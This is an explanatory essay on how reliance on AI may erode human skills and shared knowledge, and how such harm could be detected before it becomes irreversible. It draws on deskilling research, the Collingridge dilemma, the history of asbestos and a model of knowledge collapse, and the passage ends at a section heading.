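# Detecting epistemic harm from AI before it becomes irreversible

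## What is epistemic harm from AI, and when is it irreversible?

Epistemic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is damage that the use of AI does to the ability of people or societies to acquire, check, keep and pass on knowledge, and to judge for themselves. The subject drew wide attention after 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes fluent prose on request. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites figures from a report by OpenAI and the US National Bureau of Economic Research showing that some 700 million people had used ChatGPT by the middle of 2025, mostly outside work, and mostly for practical guidance, writing and looking things up. People used to do those things by reading, asking around and working things out. Getting good answers from a chatbot today may make a user worse at finding them in a few years. Such damage would build slowly,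 and some of it might be impossible to repair, so it matters a good deal whether anyone could detect it in time.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places skipped evaluation at the core of epistemic harm, which is distinct from misinformation. People ordinarily check a claim against evidence, run into counterexamples, hear objections and revise. A finished answer lets them skip these steps and still feel that they know. If this is right, correct answers can cause this harm too, and more accurate systems would not cure the problem. They might even make it worse, since people have less reason to check a source that is usually right.

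### Person, profession, society

Epistemic harm to an individual affects skill, recall, persistence and judgement. Someone who has handed every awkward email to a chatbot for two years might sit down to write a letter of condolence alone and give up at the second line. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) lists critical thinking, recall, creativity and professional judgement among the capacities that may weaken without practice. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) treats persistence, the ability to exert effort and overcome difficulty, as a sort of meta-capacity, because building any of the others is hard work.

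AI can harm a profession without harming its current members. Suppose junior lawyers at a firm used to learn by drafting contracts and having their mistakes corrected, but now an AI system writes the drafts and a partner corrects them. The contracts are as good as ever, but the juniors are no longer learning to do the partner's job. There is a similar concern in medicine. According to *Ontological deskilling*, clinicians who delegate a task to an automated system get fewer chances to repeat it and to find out what they did wrong. Janet Frances Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that unchecked deskilling can erode the capacity of organisations as well as the expertise of individuals.

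At the level of society, epistemic harm damages shared knowledge, the diversity of ideas, and warranted trust, meaning trust that follows how reliable a source really is. Say a dishwasher shows an error code. Ten years ago the owner might have asked on a public forum, and many later owners with the same code would have found the answer. Today the owner asks a chatbot, and the answer stays private. General knowledge (knowledge useful to a whole community, built up from many people's learning) often accumulates as a by-product of someone trying to learn something. According to Denton and colleagues, researchers are speculating when they suggest that AI answers could deprive general knowledge of new contributions, but there is mounting evidence that AI pulls people towards similar ideas and forms of expression.

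AI may also affect who sets the standards for evaluating evidence. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) treats both adding to a shared body of knowledge and changing a community's norms for evaluating evidence as exercises of epistemic agency. If AI agents come to do much of the research and reviewing, human peer review of their work could disappear. People would then have less basis for deciding what deserves belief.

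Harm can occur at one level without occurring at another. The dishwasher owner has lost nothing, and may have had a better answer sooner than the forum would have given, but a small piece of public knowledge was never created. A test of the owner's abilities would not detect that loss. Conversely, a million people can forget how to do something while a few thousand specialists preserve the knowledge for society.

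### Losing a skill, never acquiring one, and handing over a task

In psychology, cognitive offloading means using an external tool, such as a shopping list, to reduce the load on working memory. Offloading can lead to deskilling, but the two are distinct. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) uses "deskilling" both for a fall in the skill that a task requires and for the gradual erosion of a doctor's own reasoning. The second sense, a person's loss of a skill they had, is the one that matters for epistemic harm, because a job can become easier without hurting anyone. Chalkidis and Søgaard stress that this loss is gradual, with a skill partially eroding as practice declines.

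Students who rely on AI from the start may never acquire a skill, which medical writers call "never-skilling". *AI In Dental Education* associates never-skilling with formative training and deskilling with experienced clinicians. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that never-skilling is probably less visible than deskilling, because assessments that assume a person was once competent check for deterioration, and a skill that never formed cannot deteriorate. The same paper acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees yet, and offers only hypotheses about mechanism. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds mis-skilling, where a clinician absorbs an AI system's errors or biases and carries them into later reasoning.

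Much delegation does none of this. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes one scenario in which AI extracts data from records and frees the doctor for complicated judgement, and another in which the doctor's expertise shifts from memorising towards checking. All these cases can look alike from the outside because the patient gets a sound diagnosis in each. They differ in unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without AI. Good results achieved with AI can hide the loss of a skill, an effect known as masking.

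### What the calculator shows

People often cite the calculator as a reason not to worry about AI. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, Appiah places it in a longer series. Slide rules gave way to calculators and calculators to computers, and at each step individual virtuosity declined while overall performance rose. He thinks most deskilling is benign in the long run. That is hard to dispute for slide rules, since engineers no longer know how to use them and bridges haven't become worse as a result.

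The research on calculators in schools supports a narrower claim than the slogan. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the evidence on teaching mathematics to children aged 9 to 14, drawing on 66 meta-analyses covering more than 3,000 studies of all kinds of teaching methods. It concluded that "calculator use does not in general hinder students' skills in arithmetic," as quoted in the education magazine Tes. The passage in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice* says that calculators can improve arithmetic when teachers integrate them into the teaching of mental and other methods, but advises against daily use in primary school. Children also still need to know their number facts, because those who cannot recall them quickly may struggle with harder maths later, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's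 *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*. So the calculator is harmless to an adult who already understands multiplication, and useful to a child whose teacher decides when to use it. Neither finding covers a tool that a child can use at home, for every subject, with nobody deciding when it should be used.

Some skills, such as using a slide rule, are not worth protecting, and writers differ on how to identify those that are. The blogger carlolc, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, points out that handing a task to a machine does not show whether people still need the underlying capacity. Ferdman argues that losing an activity such as basket-weaving or even coding may be harmless, but losing the core capacities to know, create, form relationships and exert one's will never is. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) would protect the skills that make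 up individual or collective autonomy, such as making informed decisions over a lifetime and taking part in democratic decisions. It also includes capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition. That addition looks like a mistake, because the list would shrink each time the technology improved, and people would have reason to keep their own moral judgement even if a machine could imitate it.

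Appiah also considers how many people need to keep a skill. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching basic celestial navigation because satellite positioning might fail. Most sailors will never use a sextant at sea, but a few who can may be enough to guide a fleet.

By these arguments, the loss of a skill is an epistemic harm when people still need the skill even with AI at hand, and too few of them keep it to meet that need. They may need it to check what the AI produces, to take over when it fails, to learn something harder, or to run their own lives. Losing the ability to use a slide rule is not a harm by this test, because people no longer need it. People do still need celestial navigation, but a small number of trained officers can meet that need. Everyone needs to be able to weigh a politician's claim, so specialists cannot keep that skill on everyone else's behalf.

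The test's weakness is that it requires a forecast of what people will need, and someone who expects AI to catch nearly all of its own errors will predict that they need less than someone who doesn't. Appiah argues that for most work the fair comparison is between people who use AI and people who don't, regardless of what either group could do unaided. That seems right for judging the quality of today's work, but it helps less with deciding whether to believe the AI, which requires some competence of one's own.

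### What makes a loss hard to undo

A lapsed skill often comes back with practice. Several things can prevent that, and they call for different remedies.

A lost skill can be hard to recover because nobody remains to teach it. Ferdman argues that people generally cannot learn a skill just by being told about it. They need long practice, and typically a mentor who teaches both the technique and the reasons for caring about it. Manuals preserve only part of this. The Naval Academy could presumably restart its course because people who could teach it were still around. A speciality would take longer to recover a skill if the last people who practised it unaided had retired.

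Institutions can also lose the ability to run without AI while their staff remain competent. Denton and colleagues describe how added capacity raises expectations about the speed and volume of work until AI becomes a practical necessity. For example, a hospital that has halved its team of radiologists because software reads the scans first would have too few to go back to working without it, even if each one were excellent. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) goes much further and foresees institutions that come to prefer machine decisions and resist human ones, making the decline of human autonomy irrevocable. His argument is closer to a thought experiment than to a finding, and it assumes an AI that outperforms people broadly and acts in their interests, which the hospital example does not require.

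Age can also make the harm hard to reverse. Schools teach fractions before algebra, so a cohort that missed fractions has to catch up on them while learning algebra. Adults can learn fractions, but no country has a second school system to reteach an entire generation, and those people will work, vote and raise children for forty years. Failure to acquire a skill is probably harder to repair than deskilling, because people who never learned the skill have no partial memory of it to revive.

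The last obstacle is a feedback loop, in which loss causes further loss. According to Ferdman, someone who has learned to reason only shallowly never finds out what mastery is worth and so doesn't want to seek it; when enough people are in that position, the capacity for deep reasoning may atrophy across a society. Checking AI output also takes expertise, which reliance on AI may erode. Economists have modelled a similar loop for shared knowledge, in which people who learn less also leave less for others to learn from. Loops are the most worrying of these obstacles because, past some level, decline can continue without any further outside cause.

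### Where to draw the line

None of this makes recovery strictly impossible, since a determined government could rebuild almost any skill in fifty years. A useful definition of irreversibility therefore has to include a time limit. In *Beyond Remediation*, Duseja (2026) calls a harm "effectively irreversible" when "restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within governance-relevant time horizons". He proposes a threshold, the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline, past which regulators would add preventive safeguards to the usual remedies.

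"Functional equivalence" does not require restoring the past exactly. Doctors have recovered if they can diagnose as well unaided as they once did, even if they use a new method. The clause about time makes irreversibility depend on how far ahead policy can plan. A point of no return is the state beyond which recovery is not feasible within that planning period. Duseja built the definition around synthetic misinformation, defamation by AI and the displacement of workers by automation, so applying it to lost skills is an extension, though a natural one.

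Critics could object that the line between reversible and irreversible harm is a matter of discretion. Suppose a group of nurses cannot work out a drug dose by hand, and retraining them would take eight years. A minister with four years in office might call that irreversible, while a nursing school that plans over generations would not. Evaluators could also disagree about whether a hospital where a pharmacist now checks every dose has recovered the function or only moved the dependence elsewhere. A fixed rubric could lead different evaluators to the same verdict on the same case, but whoever wrote it would still have to use their discretion to decide where the line falls.

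That discretion seems tolerable. Speed limits are discretionary too, and they work because drivers know them beforehand. A regulator can similarly fix a trigger in advance, meaning the level of some measurement at which a stated response begins. People can argue about the level in public before anyone has an interest in a particular result.

### Indicators, baselines and attribution

An early-warning indicator is a measurement that changes soon enough for a response to take effect before the harm becomes irreversible. Leading indicators change before the harm occurs, while lagging indicators change only afterwards. A lagging indicator can still give early warning if the harm is reversible when it is detected. For doctors, Greengrass proposes measuring how much of the reasoning they still do in everyday use of AI, as a leading indicator, and later testing them with the AI switched off, as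 a lagging one. He hypothesizes that the everyday measures predict the test results, but this has yet to be tested.

Researchers judge any change against a baseline, which is the level measured before AI came into wide use. For many skills nobody measured this level, and people unaffected by AI get harder to find each year. If someone never acquired a skill, their own past can't serve as a baseline, so researchers have to compare them with earlier cohorts at the same stage of training.

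Attribution means showing that AI caused a measured change. Appiah mentions a study of several hundred people in Britain in which younger participants relied more on AI and scored lower on a test of critical thinking. AI may have lowered their scores, but weaker reasoners may also use AI more often, or the younger participants might have scored lower anyway. We cannot distinguish these explanations with a single round of testing.

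## Why does the harm show late, and what does the delay cost?

To tell those explanations apart, researchers would have to test repeatedly, over years, how well the same people perform without AI. Records that schools and workplaces already keep, such as marks, errors and output, are a poor substitute because they can hold steady or even improve while unaided performance falls.

### How good results hide a loss

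Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85 of every 100 tumours, and her software, working independently, finds 90. The clinic follows up anything that either of them flags, so it misses a tumour only when both miss it. Both miss 1.5% of tumours (15% of 10%), so the clinic finds 98.5 of every 100. Five years later she finds only 75 on her own, ten fewer than before, but the clinic still finds 97.5, only one fewer. If the vendor has meanwhile improved the software so that it finds 95, the clinic finds 98.75, which is more than it found before her skill declined.

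These figures are invented, and a real radiologist and her software may miss some of the same tumours. But the example shows that masking gets worse as AI gets better, because her own misses affect the result less when the software catches more. Her loss of skill would become obvious only when the software failed or was given a kind of scan it handled badly.

Staff who used an AI planning tool called RadPlan may already have lost skills without noticing. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) calls such harms "asymptomatic" and reports that the tool's strong performance concealed a decline in manual planning and quality-checking. In discussion, participants recalled near-misses that they had never connected with a loss of skill. One doubted that anyone could persuade an organisation that was now 15% faster to take the concern seriously. These are workers' own accounts, though,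 and feeling rusty is weaker evidence than a test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people are often more capable with AI but may be less capable than before without it. It describes the field evidence for that decline as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. Good performance with AI could therefore hide a large loss of skill, but nobody knows how large the loss actually is.

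### What people notice about their own use

Evidence so far suggests that many people would misjudge how much they rely on AI, so asking them may not make up for uninformative records.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, compared people's beliefs about how they use chatbots with their actual chat histories. They recruited 52 Americans who regularly took personal questions to ChatGPT or Claude, and sorted 140,834 of their messages by what the user wanted from the chatbot. For example, someone who asks what their fitness goals should be wants a decision, while someone who asks how people choose fitness goals wants help with deciding. Given eight kinds of request, only 12 of the 52 correctly picked the one they made most often, and blind guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked asking for a decision fourth, when it was first, and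 asking for considerations to weigh second, when it was second to last. After seeing the analysis, 35 expressed surprise. The sample is small and unusual, since 139 people qualified for the study and most never came back with their data.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people used AI more often than a separate group said they would prefer to, even on tasks as simple as adding 27 and 56. The group asked how they would prefer to do each task chose AI 33% of the time, while the group that did the tasks with a chatbot available used it 47% of the time. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Because the two groups were different people, the result cannot show that any one person misjudged their own behaviour. A preference is also not quite a prediction, since someone might prefer to do sums in their head and still use a chatbot that is open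 in front of them.

Experience did not seem to correct people's impressions. In a second experiment, participants expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. In a third, participants first assigned to work with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started without it. The AI-first group was also more mistaken about how much time AI saved.

Questionnaires can miss a large change in reliance. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens and keystrokes of 40 freelance programmers and estimated the fraction of steps that AI saved them on a job. Someone who took 60 steps with AI, where an average programmer would have needed 100 without it, would score 0.4. Programmers with a one-hour deadline averaged 0.451 and those with four hours averaged 0.308, which fits earlier findings that people rely on tools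 more when rushed. Yet the two groups rated their mental load almost identically. Mental load differs from reliance, so the study shows only that one common questionnaire would have missed the difference. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' own sense of whether they depended on AI did not match existing scales for measuring dependence.

People usually notice that they don't understand something because it feels difficult. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers weaken that feeling, which may explain these errors. But the errors don't all go in the same direction. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports with a standard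 adjustment.

### Trainees, memories and comparison groups

Someone who failed to acquire a skill may not need it for a long time. An accountancy firm might hire a graduate at 22 and make her a partner at 35. At first she checks invoices with AI under a manager who would notice a strange figure, but as a partner she has to notice it herself. If her training left a gap, the firm may only find out then, thirteen years after hiring her, when a dozen more intakes have trained the same way. An experienced accountant whose skills declined would at least have a record of once being better, though that record only helps if someone repeats the assessment without AI.

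People's sense of what is normal also shifts. Cheng and colleagues compare growing reliance on AI to a frog in slowly heating water. The share of messages in which their participants handed over a judgement rose gradually from late 2022 to August 2026, so there was no obvious moment to become alarmed. Something similar could happen between generations, though this is conjecture. A teacher who started in 2015 may remember what fifteen-year-olds could write by hand in an hour, but one who starts in 2030 will take that year's essays as normal, and eventually nobody in the staff room will remember anything else. If the school had kept marked essays from 2015, comparing them with current ones would help a good deal.

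Comparison groups also disappear as AI use spreads. Suppose AI use lowers pupils' unaided scores by 10 points, and researchers compare a class that uses it with a class that has agreed not to. If 40% of the second class uses it at home anyway, the measured difference shrinks to 6 points. If everyone does, the difference is zero, and researchers find no harm when it is most widespread. They could look for people who avoid AI altogether, but by then those people would probably be unusual in other ways, such as their age, income or schooling.

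### When the monitors use AI too

The people who are supposed to notice a decline may be losing the ability to do so. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes workers who become passive supervisors of an AI system and lose the awareness they need to spot anomalies or step in when it fails. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) discusses a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, whose model suggested that people working with AI can unknowingly lose the knowledge they have that the AI lacks, which is what makes a human check useful. If pupils write essays with a chatbot, teachers mark them with it and inspectors use it to summarise the marks, all three groups could miss the same problems.

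Researchers face a mild version of this problem. Cheng and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify their messages, and Padmakumar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to estimate how the programmers would have worked without AI. This is reasonable, since reading 140,000 messages by hand would take a very long time, and both teams compared samples of the output with human judgements. For instance, two experts independently labelled 219 of the messages and mostly agreed with the model. These checks depend on people who can do the labelling without asking a chatbot.

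AI companies have a lot of data on their users, but the signals they train on can mislead them. As Denton and colleagues point out, developers commonly adjust models using ratings of individual responses, and a user's satisfaction with an answer is weak evidence of whether the exchange strengthened or weakened the user's abilities. The radiologist, for example, would presumably have given her software top ratings throughout.

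### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

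More research at the start cannot fully solve the first half of the dilemma because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, young technologies are still changing and many of their effects become evident only after wide deployment. The second half comes from entrenchment, in which people make other decisions that depend on the technology. For example, if a hospital halves its team of radiologists because software reads the scans first, banning the software would not bring the radiologists back.

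Collingridge's main reply to this problem was that people should prefer decisions they can correct, and keep looking for mistakes after they decide. According to Genus and Stirling, he considered a technology forgiving when people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and when the mistake leaves them only slightly worse off than the right choice would have. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations.

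By that standard a chatbot subscription looks very easy to reverse, because a hospital can cancel it at the end of the month. Staffing decisions are much harder to reverse, since a hospital that stops training radiologists and then changes its mind will wait years for new ones. A hospital that took Collingridge's advice could buy the software, keep its training posts, and have every radiologist read some scans without the software. It would give up part of the saving to keep the option of going back.

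This reply seems right but incomplete. A hospital under pressure to cut costs may be reluctant to pay for an option it hopes never to use. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge himself counted competition among the obstacles to changing course, along with experts who defend a favoured technology against criticism. Keeping a decision correctable makes late detection less damaging, but the hospital still needs to find out that its radiologists are getting worse.

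### The timing condition

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on a simple sum. The date of detection plus the time needed to respond must fall before the point of no return. Detection in this sense includes the time people need to become convinced, since a government is unlikely to overhaul its schools because of one surprising result. The condition is

d/r + c + a < T

where d is the smallest loss that a survey can reliably detect, r is the loss per year, c is the time taken to publish and confirm the finding, a is the time before a response takes effect, and T is the date of the point of no return.

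Suppose people's unaided skill falls by 1 point a year, starting in year 0, and a national survey can detect a fall of 5 points. The loss becomes detectable in year 5. Publication and a confirming wave of the survey take another 5.5 years, and new teaching then takes 4 years to have any effect, so the response begins to work in year 14.5. If the loss becomes irreversible in year 12, the response comes 2.5 years too late, even though the loss was detectable 7 years before that point.

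The figures are made up, but changing them one at a time shows how much time each one accounts for. In the table, the assumed point of no return is when people have lost 12 points.

| Change to the example | Response takes effect | Point of no return | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 14.5 | Year 12 | No |
| Survey can detect 2.5 points | Year 12 | Year 12 | No, just too late |
| Publication and confirmation take half as long | Year 11.75 | Year 12 | Yes, barely |
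| Officials prepare the response beforehand, so it takes 1 year | Year 11.5 | Year 12 | Yes |
| Researchers measure the baseline 3 years late | Year 17.5 | Year 12 | No |
| Skill falls 2 points a year | Year 12 | Year 6 | No |

In this example, preparing a response in advance is enough, but doubling the survey's precision isn't, and that might be very expensive. The preparation could be as ordinary as writing the new curriculum and training a few teachers to deliver it. Skipping the confirming wave would also save time, but it would cause more false alarms.

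The last row shows that a faster decline leaves less time to act, even though it is easier to detect. Detection moves from year 5 to year 2.5, but the point of no return comes six years earlier, and publication and response take as long as before. With these figures, the response comes too late for any decline faster than about 0.74 points a year.

Delay does harm even if the loss never becomes irreversible. The loss grows from 5 points in year 5, when the survey could first have detected it, to 14.5 points in year 14.5, when the response starts to work. In that time, nine or ten more year groups leave school, and someone would have to find and reteach them as adults.

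Nobody knows T in practice, and a real decline may not follow a straight line. The sum is still useful because officials can estimate most of the other terms before any harm appears. A ministry that knows its surveys take five years to produce a confirmed result can work out that they would be too slow for a harm that becomes irreversible in eight years.

### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen histories of hazards that authorities recognised too late. One is about asbestos, a mineral used for insulation and fireproofing. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that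 nobody checked the patient's story, and that the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

The first proper health study came in 1930. It found asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66% of workers with twenty years or more in the job and in none of those with less than four. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. Meanwhile, researchers established that asbestos caused cancer. Lung cancer typically appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure, and mesothelioma, a normally fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. Britain banned asbestos completely in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report. The European Union followed in 1999, giving member states until 2005 to comply. By then about 3,000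 people a year were dying of asbestos-related cancers in Britain alone.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, though experts already widely accepted the evidence on mesothelioma in 1965. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965 would have avoided some 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders in costs.

Two mistakes from this history could easily recur with AI. Gee and Greenberg call the first the "latency lacuna". Every time evidence of harm arrived, it concerned the dustier factories of decades earlier, so people could say that conditions had improved and the danger had passed. Proving them wrong would take another twenty to forty years. By the time a five-year study of how AI affects skill is finished, nobody will be using the models it studied, and someone will say that the new ones are better teachers. That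 might be true, but checking it would take another five years.

The second mistake was to judge the danger by the survivors. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about the healthy pensioners at the annual party, but that group excluded the workers who had died. Senior doctors who use AI very well are similarly weak evidence that it is safe for trainees, because they learned medicine before it existed.

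The asbestos analogy fails in several ways. A lapsed skill often comes back with practice, while asbestosis and mesothelioma do not go away. Mesothelioma is also very rare without asbestos exposure, and 45 of 47 patients in an early South African study had been exposed. Weak reasoning has many causes, so it is much harder to attribute to AI. However, experiments that withdraw AI can expose a hidden loss of skill immediately, whereas doctors in 1930 could not make a hidden cancer appear sooner. AI may also weaken the judgment of the people looking for the harm, which asbestos did not do.

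ChatGPT also spread faster than asbestos, reaching hundreds of millions of people in under three years, whereas asbestos spread through industry over several decades. In its second volume of case studies, the European Environment Agency concluded that since 2001 the world had become faster at adopting technology and slower at making policy about complex problems. In the timing condition, that could mean an earlier T and a larger a.

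The asbestos case also provides little evidence about whether AI is harmful. The agency chose its cases because the harm turned out to be real, so we can't use them to estimate how often early warnings are right. It invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms, but judged none of the suggestions robust enough to include. The main problem with asbestos was poor follow-up rather than late detection. Britain had a credible warning in 1898 and strong evidence of asbestosis by 1930, but failed to act on them for most of the twentieth century.

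## Can a society's shared knowledge pass a point of no return?

The timing condition needs a date for the point of no return, but shared knowledge may not have such a point. General knowledge might fall somewhat as people turn to AI and then settle at a lower level. In that case, a late response would take a lot of effort but would still work. Alternatively, each loss might cause the next until very little was left. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) work out the conditions for each outcome in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that has not yet been peer-reviewed. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can show what a collapse would require but not how likely one is.

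### How learning for oneself teaches others

Suppose a gardener's tomato plants turn yellow. She reads about plant diseases, examines the leaves and tries a remedy. Her effort produces context-specific knowledge about her garden and general knowledge about tomatoes, and her neighbours pick up the general knowledge from her.

A gardener gets no reward for what her neighbours learn from her, so she puts in only as much effort as her own plants justify. If an app tells her to water less, she has little reason to read about plant diseases, and nobody else learns anything from her.

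General knowledge also goes out of date. New diseases arrive and old remedies stop working, so a community that stops learning gradually knows less about its current gardens. Someone who knows nothing about plant diseases gains little from examining leaves, so losing general knowledge discourages further effort to learn, which leads to further loss.

### The two equations

In the model, a new group of people makes decisions in each period. Each person estimates a general fact about the world and a fact about their own situation. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates fall within one unit of the truth.

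X stands for the stock of general knowledge. Technically it is the precision of the community's estimate of the general fact, meaning one divided by the variance of the error. When X is 1, that estimate is close enough 68% of the time, and when X is 2.4 it is close enough 88% of the time. X changes from one period to the next as follows:

next X = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + λ_G·I·e))

The innermost bracket adds what people have just learned to what they inherited. Here e is the effort each person makes, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ_G is the amount of general knowledge a unit of effort yields. The outer part then reduces this total, because the world changes between periods by an amount that depends on Σ². If Σ² is 0.2 and everyone stops learning, X falls from 2.4 to 1.6 after one period and 1.2 after two. The fall slows because there is less knowledge left to go out of date.

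People choose their effort so that a little more of it would gain them exactly as much as it cost:

ΔX·G(X)·λ_I·g(σ⁻² + λ_I·e + τ_A) = e^(α−1)

The left-hand side is the gain from a little more effort, and the right-hand side is the burden of that effort. The parameter α determines how steeply the burden rises. G(t) = 2Φ(√t) − 1 is the chance that an estimate of precision t falls within one unit of the truth, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and g is the slope of G. The bracket after g is the sum of what a person knows about their own situation. In it, σ⁻² is what they knew to begin with, λ_I·e is what they find out through effort, and τ_A is what they learn from AI. ΔX is a fixed weight for how much a decision gains from having both kinds of knowledge together, not a change in X.

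The gain is larger when X is larger, because G(X) multiplies everything else. It is smaller when AI is more accurate, because g falls when people already know more about their own situation. The left-hand side does not include the benefit to the neighbours, because each person's contribution to X is too small to affect their own decision.

### When a decline feeds on itself

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in this model, knowledge can fall into a self-reinforcing collapse only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, meaning that people cut their effort by more than roughly 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%. This elasticity equals 1/(α−1).

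The number 4 comes from what happens when X is already close to zero. If X then halves, the effort needed to stop it falling further drops to a quarter, because a small stock loses little to ageing. But people also make less effort, since the reward has fallen by about 30%. With an elasticity of 2, they halve their effort, so effort falls more slowly than the amount needed and is eventually enough to stop the decline. With an elasticity of 4, they cut it to exactly a quarter, matching the fall in the amount needed. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to less than a fifth, and X keeps falling.

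Below an elasticity of 4, AI reduces general knowledge, but the community always returns to a single healthy level, however little it starts with. Above 4, the community returns to the healthy level only if its general knowledge is above a tipping level. Below that level, its knowledge declines towards zero even if AI never improves again. More accurate AI lowers the healthy level and raises the tipping level until the two meet at a critical accuracy. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge collapses regardless of where it starts.

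An elasticity above 4 is high, because it means people would cut their effort by more than a third if the reward for it fell by a tenth. The paper gives medicine as a case where effort is probably less elastic, because doctors have to complete years of training whatever their software can do. Hobby gardeners have no required training, so they can stop reading whenever they like.

### A worked example

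This example applies the two equations to invented values, so neither the values nor the results come from the paper. It sets α = 1.2, which gives an elasticity of 5, with ΔX = 1, λ_I = 5, σ⁻² = 1, λ_G·I = 20 and Σ² = 0.2. Without AI, X settles at about 2.4 and decisions succeed 69% of the time.

People then get an AI adviser with an accuracy τ_A of 2, which gives them twice as much information about their own situation as they had at the start. The table compares keeping the adviser with withdrawing it in period four.

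| Period | X if AI stays | Successful decisions | X if AI goes in period 4 | Successful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.4 | 69% | 2.4 | 69% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 81% | 2.4 | 81% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 73% | 1.63 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 67% | 1.23 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 62% | 0.99 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 58% | 1.63 | 62% |
| 6 | 0.71 | 55% | 2.08 | 67% |

Effort falls by over 99% in period one because the reward for it drops by about 65% and, with an elasticity of 5, effort varies with the fifth power of the reward (0.35 to the fifth power is about 0.005). Decisions still improve in that period, from 69% to 81%, because people have good advice and still have all the general knowledge their predecessors left them. Decisions don't become worse than they were before AI until period three, when they are only two percentage points worse.

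Effort is therefore a leading indicator in this example, since it falls before the quality of decisions does. Anyone who judged AI by results in period one would call it a great success. As with masking in an individual, good advice hides a loss of knowledge, but here the loss is in what the community knows. In real life the timing would be much less clean, because people take up AI gradually and few would give up 99% of their learning overnight. But the order should be the same whenever people rely for a while on knowledge that they are no longer replacing.

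Withdrawing AI in period four allows a recovery, with X climbing from 0.99 to 1.63 and then to 2.08. The withdrawal looks like a mistake at first because success immediately falls from 62% to 51% and doesn't overtake the alternative until a period later. A government that reviewed such a policy after one period would probably abandon it.

Recovery time depends on how long a period lasts, which is unspecified in the model. Recovery takes a few years if a period is one year, but if a period is the time a profession needs to train a new generation, it could take most of a century, which would be beyond any ordinary planning horizon.

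### Where the point of no return lies

With the same values, the tipping level depends on AI's accuracy like this:

| AI accuracy (τ_A) | Healthy level of X | Tipping level of X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 2.4 | 0.0001 |
| 0.46 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Above 0.82 | None | Collapse from any level |

An accuracy of 2 is far above the critical level of about 0.82, so X will keep falling for as long as people have that adviser. But if they can give it up entirely, X can recover from as low as about 0.0001, and it would take tens of thousands of periods to fall that far. If they are only willing to limit the adviser's accuracy to 0.72, they have to do so before X falls below 0.1, which happens after about 50 periods. With a limit of 0.81, they have fewer than 20 periods.

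In this example, the point of no return depends on how much AI people are still able to give up. The hospital that halved its team of radiologists, for example, can't give up AI entirely, so it may reach its own point of no return much sooner.

The example is also too optimistic about recovery, because people in the model never lose the ability to learn. When AI disappears, they resume their effort at once and learn as much from each hour as their predecessors did. People who have been out of practice for years would presumably learn less, and those who never acquired the skill would learn less still. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) partly addresses this with a model in which skill grows with use and fades without it, while people rely on AI according to how well it has recently performed. In that model, small differences in initial skill or reliance can lead to different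 long-run outcomes.

### A moratorium, then a cap

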